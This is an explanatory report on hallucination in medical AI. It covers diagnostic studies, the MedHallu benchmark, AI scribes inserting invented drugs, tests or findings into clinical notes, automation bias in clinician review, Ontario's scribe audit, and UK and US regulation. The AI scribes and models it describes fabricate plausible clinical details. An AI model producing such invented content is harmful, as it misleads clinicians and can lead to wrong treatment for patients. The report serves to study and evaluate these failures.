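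The hallucinations were often made-up details that supported the model's diagnosis. Models that hallucinated less also tended to diagnose more accurately. Within a single model, though, the diagnosis was about as likely to be correct whether or not the answer contained a hallucination, except in GPT-3.5, where the two were weakly linked. A correct diagnosis was therefore little evidence that the rest of the answer was accurate.

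Claude 3.5 Sonnet's top diagnosis was correct in 48.9% of its answers, compared with 24.3% for 22 experienced gastroenterologists, who could use search engines and textbooks. A model can therefore diagnose more accurately than specialists and still invent something in one answer out of five. Even Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the highest hallucination rate, matched the specialists' average accuracy.

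Other studies count any wrong answer as a hallucination. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks. Its tests come from Med-HALT, a 2023 benchmark that includes nonsensical questions and multiple-choice questions with no correct option. Other Med-HALT tasks give a model a paper's title and ask for its web link. Failure to recall a link is a poor measure of how safely a model answers a patient's question, and a model with a search tool could look up the link.

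The median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free responses 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for models specialised in medicine. This gap may reflect differences in the models' overall ability rather than the effect of medical training, since the general group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's strongest models at the time, while the medical group included MedGemma, a much less capable open model. Warner and colleagues tested the effect of training more fairly by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from. The medical versions usually scored higher on medical tasks, but those scores don't show whether the training also reduces hallucination.

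The 0% rates come from a smaller experiment in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. Seven clinicians checked answers about 20 published hospital cases. When the models were asked to suggest a diagnosis, the clinicians found no hallucinations from OpenAI's o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a 22% rate for GPT-4o.

The clinicians disagreed a lot about the type of hallucination, with agreement averaging 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical labels). In one timeline written by GPT-4o, one clinician objected to a missing stomach operation, another to the handling of two earlier visits, and a third to findings placed at the wrong time. The missing operation is an omission, so the counts include omissions as well as invented facts. With only 20 cases and this much disagreement, a rate of 0% is weak evidence that a model never hallucinates.

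### Reasoning, sources and permission to abstain

In the same study, adding "Let's think step by step" to each question significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, and fewer to gaps in knowledge.

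Many newer models reason before answering without being told to, so telling them to do so probably helps less now. Warner and colleagues found that scores rose almost steadily as they allowed models more reasoning. In their tests, models also tended to write more on questions they got wrong, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't indicate that the answer is correct.

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly the effects of supplying a source and allowing a model to abstain. The benchmark tests whether models can detect a bad answer, which is a different skill from avoiding one. It contains 10,000 questions based on research abstracts, each with a correct answer and a deliberately bad one. A language model wrote the bad answers, and the researchers generally kept those that fooled at least one of three other models. They labelled answers that fooled all three as hard.

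They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really are bad) with recall (the share of bad answers that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o had the best score on the hard answers, 0.625. If half the answers are bad, a program that flags every answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. So even the best model may have scored below a program that did no checking. But the researchers chose the hard answers for their ability to fool models, and naturally occurring hallucinations may be easier to spot.

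Many of the bad answers also don't involve invented facts. About 76% are classified as misinterpretation of the question. In the researchers' example, a question about whether vitamin C helps patients with sepsis survive gets the true but irrelevant answer that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immunity. Fabricated evidence, such as a made-up clinical trial, accounts for only 0.5% of the benchmark.

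The table shows how four of the models performed on their own, with the relevant passage, and with permission to answer "not sure".

| Model | F1 alone | F1 with the passage | F1 with "not sure" allowed | Share answered with "not sure" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.877 | 0.795 | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.666 | 98.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.852 | 0.762 | 27.9% |
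| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 0.484 | 0.424 | 0.488 | 99.7% |

The passage helped nearly every model, though OpenBioLLM did worse with it. GPT-4o mini improved enough to overtake GPT-4o working without the passage. These gains are probably close to the most that retrieval could offer, because the researchers supplied the text each question was based on, whereas a search tool has to find the right text first. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* tested models with live web search and found that a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 benefited clearly, while DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini gained less.

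GPT-4o scored higher when it was allowed to abstain, but it then judged only about a third of the answers. A doctor who can look up the rest may prefer this, but a patient with nobody else to ask may not. GPT-4o mini almost never abstained, so offering the option does not ensure that a model will use it when uncertain.

Benchmarks can also discourage abstention. Med-HALT's scoring formula gives one point for a correct answer and deducts a quarter of a point for anything else. "I don't know" therefore loses as many points as a wrong answer, so always guessing maximizes a model's expected score.

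### Do clinicians notice?

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* also reports a survey of 70 clinicians, in which 91.8% said they had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought such hallucinations could harm patients. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 70, so some respondents presumably skipped those questions. The clinicians who chose to take part may also have been unusually interested in the problem.

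The survey is reasonable evidence that many clinicians have caught a model making a false statement. It can't show how many false statements they missed, because clinicians can only report the ones they noticed. Measuring that would require giving them answers with known errors and counting how many they catch. The gastroenterology results suggest including answers with a correct diagnosis but a false supporting detail, since a clinician who agrees with the diagnosis has less reason to check how the model reached it.

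## What harm can follow, and what is meant to prevent it?

An invented sentence in a patient's record can lead to injury if the clinician approves it, someone later relies on it, and the patient gets the wrong treatment as a result. There is less evidence for each step than for the one before it. AI scribes write plausible falsehoods, such as an aspirin allergy that nobody mentioned, and clinicians approve some of them. Researchers know much less about what later readers do with those errors.

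*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) comes closest to testing how errors in a record affect its later readers. The researchers added synthetic AI-written content, including tentative diagnoses that the records did not support, to hospital records that predate language models. When language models then summarised the records, unsupported diagnoses passed into the summaries, and standard quality metrics did not detect them. A clinician on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automated evaluator on 22.

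Some hospitals already use models to summarise records, so an AI-written note may next go to another model, which could pass on a diagnosis that a doctor might have questioned. Elsayed (2026), in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, describes an older way for errors to spread, in which clinicians copy text, errors included, from one note into the next. Elsayed draws this from earlier literature and adds no new measurements.

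### Has anyone been hurt?

There appears to be no public case in which investigators traced a patient's injury to text that a scribe or speech recogniser invented. The closest is one mild adverse event in a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), in which physicians used a scribe in roughly 15,000 visits over two months. The trial may have missed other events, because the researchers learned about errors by surveying the physicians, who could report only what they noticed.

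Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, looked for safety risks in routine clinical use by studying comments that physicians at a large US hospital system left between June 2024 and October 2025 about notes from Abridge, another commercial scribe. Of the 390 comments related to safety, 72 concerned medication errors such as wrong drug names or doses. Some physicians also reported that the scribe had recorded conditions that patients did not have.

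These comments show that dangerous errors occur in real consultations, but not how often. Physicians commented on fewer than 1% of the 50,123 consultations. Of the 470 physicians, 415 never commented, while one left 151 comments. As Dai and colleagues point out, a physician may correct an error without reporting it. The comments also describe errors that someone caught, which are the least likely to hurt a patient.

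Harm from an error that nobody caught would be hard to recognise. Suppose an AI scribe adds a diabetes drug to a patient's medications and the clinician approves the note. Months later, a doctor at another hospital continues the drug, and the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low. The first clinician's name is on the note, so the error looks like a human mistake. Only the recording could show that nobody mentioned the drug, and by then it may no longer exist. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that scribes are safe.

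### Does a clinician's approval catch the errors?

Deleted recordings were one of the critics' main complaints in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an AP investigation carried by Fortune. Nabla said it erased the audio for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Critics also pointed out that OpenAI itself recommended against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". Nabla replied that clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but added that this requirement could change.

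Sign-off has one advantage over automated checks, because a clinician who was in the room can remember that nobody mentioned a drug, even if the speech recogniser has put it in the transcript. The benefit depends on how often clinicians notice such errors.

*For the record*, a review of research on AI documentation, provides the most favourable figure. It cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a language model's inventions may be harder to spot than speech-recognition errors, because a misheard word often produces an odd sentence, while an invented examination reads like a real one.

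Clinicians leave errors even in notes they write themselves. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two research collections with the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A more lenient reviewer would probably have found fewer, and writing a note is a different task from checking one. But a clinician who misstates a fact when writing may also overlook the same error in a draft.

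People also tend to trust automated output too much, which is called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

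Reading a mammogram is harder than remembering whether a patient mentioned an allergy, so these figures probably overstate the problem for scribes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Still, the experiment suggests that experience alone may not protect a clinician from a plausible false statement.

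Clinicians also differ in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs that included 141 scribe users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their AI-written notes. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. Nearly all of the AI-written notes were corrected by 41%, and 16% corrected a tenth or less. Some of the GPs who rarely make corrections may have a better scribe or simpler consultations, and others may be reading less carefully, but the survey doesn't show which.

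Automated checks could help, but they are poor at finding omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight checker designs in which a language model compares a note with its transcript. They gave each checker a sound note and a copy with one error, and measured how often it scored the flawed copy lower. The checkers did so 79% to 94% of the time when the copy contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance would give 50%. Physicians may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

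Breaking the task into steps helped. A checker that first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note caught 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of good notes. Automated checking is therefore more promising for hallucinations than for omissions, provided the transcript is accurate.

### What clinicians get in return

Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of working. The trial began in November 2024, nine days after the AP article. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that average writing time per note fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group, to 3 minutes 49 seconds, and by 18 seconds in the control group. Nabla therefore saved about 23 seconds per note compared with the control group. DAX produced no significant saving.

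The physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, though. If all the time saved came from those visits, it would be more than a minute per visit. Physicians who choose to use a scribe regularly might therefore save more time than the average.

Both scribes seemed to reduce stress. Scores on a burnout scale improved by about 7% relative to the control group. But these were secondary results, and the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their answers. Physicians also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns.

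Other studies also suggest that scribes reduce burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but the study had no control group. Consultant360 reports that a second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, found less work exhaustion but no significant gain in professional fulfilment. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rates the evidence for time savings as low certainty, and its range of plausible effects includes no saving.

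The time savings may also conflict with careful review. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, longer than physicians in the Nabla group spent writing an average note. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but a clinician who checked every sentence could easily lose a 23-second saving. The benefit to well-being looks better supported. A less exhausted doctor may also make fewer mistakes, though none of these studies measured whether patients were safer.

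### Ontario's test of 20 approved scribes

A government buyer can test AI scribes before clinicians use them. Ontario did, but gave the results little weight when it approved vendors. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026), a report by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, examined how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, had approved 20 scribe vendors.

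Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then judged the resulting notes. The auditors reviewed their comments and found problems with all 20 approved vendors:

| Problem | Vendors | Examples or detail |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 of 20 | Blood tests or a therapy referral nobody mentioned; "no masses found" |
| Wrong information | 12 of 20 | A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed |
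| Missing mental-health details | 17 of 20 | In at least one of the two notes |

Each count is a share of vendors, so the 45% in the first line is the share with a hallucination in at least one of their two notes. That means between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes contained one, or 23% to 45%, which is broadly in line with the rates per note in other studies. The drug errors are more alarming, since most of the approved products got a prescription wrong in a test of only two consultations.

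Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points used to score vendors, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, but there was no minimum accuracy score. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still reached the 371 points it needed, because the other criteria were worth 437.

The results could even make the products look better than they were. Vendors generated their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but nobody supervised the process. A vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best note. But the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, so the tests were more than a year old when the audit appeared. Some of the products have probably improved since, and the counts are a poor guide to their current performance, though the criticism of the scoring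 doesn't depend on the age of the tests.

Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave them enough. It agreed to set minimum scores in future, citing security and privacy but not accuracy. The auditors also found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. Supply Ontario promised to explore whether future contracts could require this confirmation, and to consider live demonstrations.

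### England's rules after July 2026

The Ontario auditors cited Britain as a model because NHS England had told hospitals to use only scribes registered as medical devices. That changed on 29 July 2026. The MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, explains in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that a product is not a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A scribe is a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves notes without review and orders tests by itself.

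Whether software legally counts as a medical device depends on its maker's intended purpose. Summarising software becomes a device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis", but an AI scribe does not become one just because it accidentally produces a made-up diagnosis. The MHRA expects makers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before relying on warnings. However, its guidance is advice on how to read the law, and most of it is not enforceable in itself.

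The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that summarising involves judging what matters, and that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports similar dismay among doctors and patient advocates, who object that doctors are not trained to assess these products. The industry body techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) welcomes the clarity.

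The critics have a point about responsibility, but the old rule offered less protection than it might seem, because scribes needed only Class I registration, the lowest level, which does not require certification by an outside body. The more important loss is probably the legal duty of medical device makers to monitor their products after sale. For an ordinary scribe, that work now falls mainly to the hospital.

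NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, advises hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer, prepare a safety case and a hazard log, and regularly audit notes using data they collect independently of the vendor. Suppliers must also meet a separate NHS safety standard, whether or not their product is a medical device. NHS England keeps a list of suppliers, but they certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their paperwork is complete. One passage of the guidance still describes AI summarisation as likely to make a product a medical device, which contradicts the revised text.

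Clinicians must review and approve each output before anyone acts on it. In their joint letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA ask hospital boards to make sure that this happens, that staff know about automation bias, and that everyone understands how to report incidents. Hospitals should send safety reports through their local systems to a national database. The letter sets no target for how many errors reviewers should catch.

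NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (March 2026) does not require clinicians to get a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe. They must, however, announce the scribe at the start of the session and switch to ordinary notes if the patient objects. Elsayed recommends explicit consent instead.

Once a clinician has signed off the summary, the hospital may delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Deleting them protects privacy, but then nobody can investigate an error that the clinician missed. A hospital could use the exception to keep a random sample of recordings for a limited time and check the signed summaries against them. That would measure how well sign-off catches errors while still protecting most patients' privacy.

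### The United States and the WHO

American rules are looser, and Dai and colleagues say it is ambiguous whether scribes count as medical devices under them. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, excludes administrative software and some clinical decision support software from the Food and Drug Administration's definition of a device. As in Britain, a product that only drafts notes for review has a better case for exclusion than one that recommends treatment.

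The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary joint guidance in September 2025. It advises hospitals to monitor AI tools after introducing them, tell patients about their use where appropriate, and report safety problems confidentially. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models went further, recommending that governments require independent audits after large-scale release, but it is also non-binding.

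The clearest American example of enforcement involved Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records. It had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy claims were probably false and could have misled hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled in September 2024 without paying a fine. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a rate, it must explain what the rate means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. The settlement binds only Pieces, so other vendors can advertise a hallucination rate without the same disclosures, subject to ordinary consumer protection law.
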